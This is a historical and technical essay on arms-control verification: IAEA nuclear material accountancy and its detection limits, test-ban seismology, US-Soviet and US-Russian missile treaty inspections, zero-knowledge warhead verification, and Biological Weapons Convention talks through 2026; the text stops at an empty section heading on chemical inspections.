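In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model inspection agreement and asked the Director General to use it in negotiations with each treaty member that had no nuclear weapons. The IAEA published the model as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is still the basis for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material.

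The system works like a financial audit, in which the state keeps the accounts and inspectors check them against what they find in the plants. It aims to detect promptly any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the IAEA doesn't have to show that missing material went into a bomb. Its Board may report a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that the state has diverted nothing. On paper, then, doubt counts against the state, as it did against drug companies after 1962.

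### Accounts, inspections and seals

A government first reports all the nuclear material it has to declare. Uranium in mines and ore mills is exempt, and the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The IAEA compiles a national inventory from the initial report and updates it from later ones.

For accounting purposes, the IAEA treats each plant as one or more material balance areas. In each area it must be possible to measure everything that enters or leaves and to establish how much is inside. The operator records every change. Usually once a year, staff take a physical inventory, measuring or estimating all the material on hand. The state sends the IAEA the result and a list of every batch within 30 days.

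Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. They may count and weigh containers, take samples for a laboratory and test the operator's instruments. On routine inspections they may visit only agreed "strategic points", where they can measure or watch the material. A state can ask for a separate balance area around a secret industrial process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process.

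The agreement limits how much the IAEA may inspect. For a plant that handles plutonium, the normal maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. For a plant with 8,000 kg, the maximum is about 2,680 days, or nine inspectors working full time. The consultants of 1946 had thought a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plutonium plants and a week at most others, although some visits may be unannounced. Governments can also reject individual inspectors.

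Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring its contents, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, there is less need to measure them again. Cameras record movements, and at some reactors radiation counters register each bundle of used fuel as it leaves the core. The equipment sits in enclosures designed to show tampering. A broken seal or a lighting failure does not prove that material was removed, so inspectors have to go back and measure it again.

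These methods suit most reactors, where the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count and identify. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas are harder to check, because inspectors have to measure the material rather than count it. When enrichment plants first came under IAEA safeguards, the agency had no experience with them and only limited experience with reprocessing plants.

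### How much material, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 does not define a significant quantity or say how soon a diversion must be detected, so the IAEA set its own figures. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

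| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
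| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are based on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. Even so, the one-month goal is too slow for plutonium metal, which a prepared state could make into bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect that it was missing. The 8 kg figure may also be too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

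The IAEA applied the quantity goal to each plant separately. A state that took 4 kg from each of two plants would have enough for a bomb without exceeding the limit at either. It could also move material from one plant to another so that inspectors counted it twice. To counter such borrowing, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time or within a short period.

### Why the accounts rarely balance

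At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If the physical inventory finds 207 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. At a reactor or a store of separate items, the unaccounted-for amount should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles material in bulk, the IAEA expects a nonzero amount. It can be negative, which means the inventory found more plutonium than the plant should have had.

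Measurement is one reason. The 2001 glossary gives the uncertainty that operators should expect when they close a balance, as a share of the material handled: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These figures are standard deviations, so the error will exceed them in about one balance in three. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a scale that always reads slightly low.

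Some of the material is also hard to measure, such as powder stuck to equipment and plutonium left in scrap and in the metal casing of used fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) describes a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan that started up in 1988 and had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments could measure such deposits only to within about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if the measurements showed the full 69 kg, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

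The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the plutonium. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, publicized the dispute in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone had stolen plutonium. But it took years to establish where dozens of kilograms had gone, even though the safeguards had a one-month detection goal. The model agreement also bars the IAEA from publishing most of what it learns from inspections, which made it harder to pressure the operator.

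In January 2003 Japan reported that, since 1977, the nearby reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to fuel casings, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have derived such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

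### What a large reprocessing plant could lose

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.

A real loss of 132 kg would therefore trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected 95% of the time, the loss would have to be another 132 kg larger, or about 263 kg in total (3.29 × 80), which is enough for more than 30 bombs. If somebody took a single significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

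Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman recounts, Miller considered the reprocessing plant planned for Rokkasho in Japan, which was to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He calculated that, with annual inventories, a loss would have to exceed 246 kg before inspectors could be 95% certain that it was not a measurement error. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the IAEA's own detection goals, which safeguards at plants of this size did not meet.

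The IAEA had already accepted this calculation. It used the same formula, 3.29 times the measurement uncertainty times the amount of material handled, to set a weaker goal for plants where it could not detect a loss of 8 kg. Its revised criteria of 1991 omitted that goal. Lyman suggests that the omission may have hidden how little accountancy could detect, though some people saw it as a move to higher standards. Lyman and Miller both wanted stricter safeguards on civil plutonium, but the calculation depends only on the IAEA's formula and its figure for measurement uncertainty.

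### More frequent balances and more surveillance

One remedy is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps running records and estimates how much material is in each tank, so inspectors do not have to wait for the annual inventory. If the 8,000 kg plant closed its balance every month, it would handle about 667 kg between balances. An uncertainty of 1% would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg within a month. That is a large improvement, but 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities, and the calculation leaves out the error in estimating what is in the tanks.

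Replacing annual balances with monthly ones would hinder a slow thief less than a fast one. Somebody who took 0.7 kg a month would have a significant quantity after a year without causing a noticeable shortfall in any month. Inspectors can add the monthly results together, which makes a loss of about 76 kg over the year reliably detectable if the measurement errors are independent and partly cancel out. If the errors come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they do not cancel, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is again 263 kg.

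Testing every month also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest plant has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. If inspectors raise the monthly alarm threshold to bring that annual chance down to 5%, the smallest loss they can reliably detect in a month rises from 22 kg to more than 28 kg. Lyman argues that the public would now tolerate more false alarms in return for better detection. But with annual balances, accepting a 20% false-alarm rate would reduce the smallest reliably detectable loss only from 263 kg to about 199 kg. Better measurements or more frequent balances would reduce it further.

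Inspectors also use cameras, seals and radiation monitors. Stolen plutonium has to leave through a door or a pipe, and a monitor there may detect 8 kg that would fall within the measurement uncertainty of the annual balance. But if a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again, and in a large bulk plant the new measurement is as uncertain as the old one. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) also warned that automation and remote handling might make nuclear material less accessible for verification.

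An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested these methods. In 2001 its operator and officials from Euratom, which inspected the plant, described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, the loss went unnoticed for eight months, although nobody was trying to hide it and Euratom had the same one-month goal as the IAEA. The accounting staff noticed the loss before the safety instruments revealed it, but the accounts were far too slow to stop a state from making a bomb.

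### Sampling the containers

Someone stealing nuclear material can hide the theft in measurement error and leave the plant's records accurate, or can falsify the records, for example by listing an empty container as full. With falsified records, the accounts may balance perfectly, and inspectors will discover the theft only if they check that container.

Inspectors seldom need to check every container. If they choose n out of N at random, any particular container has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out. If d containers are false, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the theft, gives the IAEA's rule:

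n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a store has 200 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. A thief has to empty 16 of them to obtain 8 kg. If inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all 16, they need to check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)), or about 27 containers. With 4 kg in each container, the thief would have to empty only two, and inspectors would need to check 137.

Inspectors also have to consider a thief who takes 8 kg by removing 40 grams from each of the 200 containers. Any sample would then include containers that are short of plutonium, but a quick test that only confirmed the presence of plutonium would miss the 8% shortage. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between simple checks for empty containers and more precise measurements for small shortages.

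The IAEA defines a "high" detection probability as 90% and a "low" one as 20%. At the low level, inspectors would check only three of the 200 half-kilogram containers. By the earlier deterrence calculation, a 20% chance of detection deters a state only if it expects to lose more than four times as much from exposure as it would gain.

The sampling rule applies to any list of countable objects, including AI chips, but the list must be complete. If the state keeps another 50 containers in an undeclared building, inspectors can check all 200 on the list and find nothing wrong.

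### Correct declarations, incomplete declarations

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But the inspection procedures did much less to help the IAEA find undeclared material.

For their first inspections, inspectors could go wherever the state's initial report, or inspections based on it, showed nuclear material. Later, routine access covered only the strategic points. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere if it thought the state's information was inadequate, but it had to consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refused, the Board could demand access that it considered essential and urgent. The power to request special inspections was of little use unless the IAEA already had a reason to suspect a particular place,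 and most of the IAEA's information came from the state.

In practice, inspectors checked whether declarations were correct but did little to look for omissions. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe diversion from declared sites as the only route to a bomb that traditional safeguards were designed to detect. This was the most important choice in the system, because better scales and more frequent material balances could reduce the 263 kg figure but could not reveal anything about a plant that inspectors never visited.

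The limits throughout the model agreement reflect the commercial worries of governments that accepted inspections, notably West Germany and Japan. The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs and must keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. A state can also require inspectors to study sensitive plant designs on its premises rather than take copies away.

Broader searches would have cost governments more and intruded further on their sovereignty. The treaty's unequal terms also gave states without nuclear weapons little reason to volunteer for more inspection. These objections persisted, and a study by the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (NPPP, 2016) attributes the failure to adopt long-discussed improvements in safeguards to industry opposition, concerns about sovereignty, and cost.

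Routine accounting was probably also easier to accept for diplomatic reasons. Inspectors could count fuel at every declared reactor without accusing any government, whereas asking to search an undeclared building would have implied that the government might be lying. The model agreement therefore largely avoided the public suspicion that the consultants of 1946 had feared.

Most governments could want such limits for ordinary commercial and political reasons, but they also protected any government with a secret weapons programme. Such a government could keep accurate accounts at its declared plants and do the forbidden work elsewhere, as Iraq was doing before inspectors uncovered its programme in 1991.

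## Treaties between nuclear rivals, 1958 to 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty put no limits on the arsenals of the nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited some of their weapons through separate agreements. In most of these, each side checked the other without an international agency. Their first long negotiation was about nuclear tests.

### The inspection quota of 1963

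Fallout from open-air tests had made a test ban popular by the mid-1950s. In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They agreed fairly easily that instruments could pick up explosions in the air and the oceans. But a deeply buried explosion releases no debris, and distant instruments can detect it only by seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

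*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the one method of telling explosions from earthquakes that the experts accepted. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. After an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. But background noise often hid the first movement. The experts also had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

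The delegates recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. William Penney, the British delegate who proposed it, expected it to identify 90% of events at least as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

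American estimates soon became gloomier. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Part of the error came from converting seismic magnitude (m) into explosive yield in kilotons (Y). Around 1960 American experts used the formula

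m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log₁₀ Y

which makes magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Differences in the rock account for the gap. A Soviet test could therefore be more than seven times smaller than the Americans assumed and still register at 4.75.

Another worry was that a country could deliberately hide a test. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker than normal, though a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Such a cavity also proved hard to make. An American project planned to build one for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

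In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union withdrew that offer in November 1961. Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, at two or three, and by February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments and that neither came from a seismologist. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

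The difference between three and seven inspections did matter. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognised a test site when they reached it. Seven inspections would find the test 58% of the time, and three would find it 25% of the time. By the earlier deterrence calculation, three inspections would deter only a government that expected to lose more than three times as much from exposure as it would gain from an undetected test. But weapon designers usually need several tests. If two of the 12 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 85% with seven inspections and 45% with three.

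On these figures, a compromise of five inspections might have been good enough, but Moscow regarded inspections as espionage, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not mention verification, because each side could detect such tests with its own sensors and other monitoring tools, known as national technical means. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors to enter the other side's territory.

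The omission let the arms race continue. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, or about one a week.

### A sensor network before a treaty

A better way to identify explosions emerged as negotiators were concluding the 1963 treaty. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but when their interior waves are equally strong, the earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times larger. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. The network recommended in 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that.

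In 1976 governments at the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from East, West and neutral countries. It had no authority to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Its members designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tried it out in three large exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The design for the last exercise combined about 20 arrays of instruments with 30 single stations, and its planners expected it to locate events down to about magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America.

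When governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1994, they therefore had a design that scientists from rival countries had developed together. The 1996 treaty provides for about 300 stations that record waves in the ground, oceans and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than a kiloton. The treaty also settled the old quarrel over who decides on inspections. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve an inspection, and no country has a veto.

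No such inspection has taken place, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The experts' long collaboration removed a technical excuse for refusing a ban, but it took 18 years and the end of the Cold War before governments opened the negotiations that used their work.

### What an inspection gives away

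The Soviet complaint about spying was convenient, but it had some merit. An American intelligence report had similarly concluded in 1951 that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also reveal more about American forces.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, develop a general theory of this problem. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but inspectors looking for banned missiles at a base also learn where its defences are weak. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting side would gain more by using that knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is below that level.

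Suppose that deterring a state takes a 60% chance of detection, and that satellites and spies provide 30%. Inspectors could supply the rest, but with enough access to bring the chance to 50%, they would already learn where to strike. No agreement would then satisfy both sides. Better satellites could solve the problem by raising the chance of detection to 60% without any inspection. So could an inspection method that reveals less about anything besides banned activity. The problem is harder where banned and permitted work share the same buildings, as in the chemical and biological industries or, Daley argues, AI data centres.

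The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s that limited battleships fit this account. Battleships took years to build, largely in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and inspectors would have found out.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of access would support an agreement however tempting it was to cheat. A state whose cheating was caught at once would be no better off than in an open arms race, and both sides would save money by avoiding the race. This assumes that the injured side would respond as readily as it would have without a treaty, which Iklé doubted.

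The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance because nobody can measure either level of access. Coe and Vaynman partly address this problem by using records of what officials feared at the time, but those fears can change even when the secrets stay the same.

### From satellites to factory gates

By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines well enough for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) to succeed where a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. One of the resulting agreements froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and another, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against them. Neither provided for inspectors, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide what they were meant to photograph.

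Both countries could use satellites to count silos and submarine launch tubes, but not the warheads on each missile. They were learning to fit several on each, and over the next decade they added thousands of warheads without exceeding the limits on launchers.

Missiles on trucks were much harder to track by satellite. When the two governments began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes.

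The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to declared sites at short notice. They also permanently monitored the gate of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors could scan part of a missile as it left, which was enough to identify its type without exposing design details.

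By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, though they could remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles at undeclared sites. But the ban covered the whole class, so a single missile seen anywhere would prove a breach. Under the 1946 plan, any uranium mine outside the international authority would have proved a breach in the same way.

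Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to inspections that revealed less. Their evidence also shows a political change in Moscow. The factories held much the same secrets as before, but leaders decided that the generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to such domestic upheavals, including changes of leadership.

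The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more. The two sides notified each other when missiles moved and shared the data missiles transmitted during test flights. A further agreement, in force from 2003, limited warheads but had much weaker provisions for checking them.

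New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They then chose one missile, and their hosts opened it and covered the warheads with shrouds so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

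Ten of the 18 inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. If all ten were at missile bases, and a country with 400 missiles had secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them, inspectors would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one in a year. If only four missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10%, but so few extra warheads would hardly matter against a permitted 1,550. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that, generally, a ban on all nuclear weapons would need much closer monitoring than a limit of 100.

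New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry a dozen or more. It did not cover warheads in storage or on short-range weapons. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, so the treaty's limit applied to less than a third of each arsenal.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Deeper cuts would require inspectors to confirm that an object presented for dismantling is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation could prove that, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design, which the owner wants to keep secret and other countries should not learn.

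From the 1990s, American, Russian and British laboratories worked on information barriers. These are sealed units whose instruments measure, for example, whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A processor compares the results with the agreed values and shows inspectors only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the electronics. The owner worries that the unit secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green for a fake.

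Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography, convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that two objects are the same. Inspectors choose a reference warhead, for instance from a deployed missile picked at random, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles. A beam of neutrons then passes through the reference and, separately, through the object under test.

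Detectors behind each object count the neutrons that get through. These counts alone would form a picture of the warhead, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a complementary number. If the agreed total is 10,000, the owner preloads 7,000 where a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through, and 1,500 where it lets 8,500 through. Every detector should end up near 10,000, whatever the warhead's design.

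Random variation in the totals reveals nothing either, because the preloaded numbers vary at random in the same way as real counts. The typical scatter is therefore √10,000, or 100, at every detector. An object that let through 3,600 neutrons instead of 3,000 would produce a total of about 10,600, which exceeds the expected 10,000 by six times the typical scatter.

The owner might try to preload a set of detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the owner must prepare two sets, and the inspector then decides which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A set prepared for the fake ends up behind the reference warhead half the time and exposes the fraud. An owner who cheats this way has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection over five independent rounds, and a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so there are no electronics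 to tamper with.

In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the technique on arrangements of metal cubes. No treaty has used either this technique or an information barrier to verify the dismantling of warheads. Both methods could confirm that a declared warhead is genuine but could not find undeclared ones.

### Breaches and endings

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of INF, START I and New START, and says the few known attempts at serious violations were detected. That is a good record for detection, although it would not include any violation that went undetected. Detecting a violation does not ensure compliance, as two cases show.

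The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the government dismantled it. The satellites had detected the radar early enough, since it never went into operation, but the Soviet government took six more years to admit the violation and did so when it wanted a new arms treaty.

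The second case involved a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then, over a shorter distance, from a mobile one. Either test alone might have looked legal, but together they pointed to a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so American officials relied on their own intelligence. In 2014 they publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it and said the missile's range was 480 km.

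The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed it to build such missiles too. This was close to what Iklé had called restoration, but Russia kept its missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control, argues that the United States habitually hesitates to act on violations in order to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal support that criticism. But a faster withdrawal would not have removed the missile, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was dismantled while the United States was still in the ABM Treaty.

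New START expired in February 2026 without a comparable dispute over banned weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, though it said it would respect the limits. Each country can still watch the other by satellite, but the treaty no longer obliges either to leave its missiles visible.

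Nothing had replaced the treaty by late November 2026. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow said it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

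Washington wants China in any new agreement. China has more than 600 warheads. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, it insists that the two larger nuclear powers make substantial cuts first. Russia also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons.

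## Inspecting the chemical and biological industries, 1972 to 2026

Missile inspectors visited a rival government's bases. A ban on chemical or biological weapons also affects private companies, because they own much of the equipment that makes pesticides or vaccines, and that equipment can also make weapons. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspectors. Two decades later they banned chemical weapons and agreed to regular inspections of private plants.

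### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins unless the type and quantity have a peaceful justification. Compliance therefore depends largely on intent, since a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders doubted their military value, so it gave up little by joining a treaty even though it could not verify that others complied.

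The Soviet Union also joined, but it expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and its factories could have produced anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but had no right to visit, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Outside scientists who reached the city in 1992 found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the military was responsible.

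Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. British and American officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts offered innocent explanations and the visits produced no conclusive proof. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied much more detail. Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. Pasechnik's evidence came about 15 years after the programme began, far too late for timely detection.

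### Why the protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. American drug companies feared that visiting inspectors would learn how they grew their products. They had more reason to fear this than chemical companies did, since an inspector could regrow a valuable strain from a few cells on a swab. Biodefence laboratories handle dangerous germs to develop protection against them, so inspectors might learn where a country's defences were weak. Iran and several developing countries also wanted the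 protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, while the United States wanted to keep those controls.

American officials also doubted that the protocol would catch anyone. Inspectors can look for missing plutonium because replacing it takes a reactor and months of work, but bacteria can multiply quickly. With enough tanks and nutrients, one gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would in theory grow to about a tonne in 20 hours. Inspectors who take an inventory of a government's germs therefore learn little about how much it could have next week, and a visit to a vaccine plant gives them little evidence of what the plant will make after they leave.

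This was a good argument about small programmes, but it is less convincing for one the size of Biopreparat, which would have had to either declare dozens of sites and risk visits or omit them and risk detection. The protocol might have made such a programme more expensive and harder to hide, even if it could not prove that a country had no biological weapons.

### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group, which decides by consensus, to consider verification and six other topics. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had one five-day session left, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament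 office, scheduled for 7–11 December.

The amount of agreed text overstates the progress of the talks, because if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. In August delegates were still arguing over export controls, as they had been in 2001, and over whether verification measures could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, and adds that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding".

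The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended another working group to develop declarations, on-site checks and other measures, so even a successful report would not create an inspectorate. The new group would report to a conference due in 2032, unless members called a special one sooner. The draft would also raise the treaty's permanent staff from four to seven.

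In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the treaty. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats the pledge as an unexpected political opening, but the American objection to binding measures eleven months later suggests that the opening was narrow. Still, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, which may be partly because of the ban and partly because germs are difficult to use as weapons.

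### How chemical inspections work

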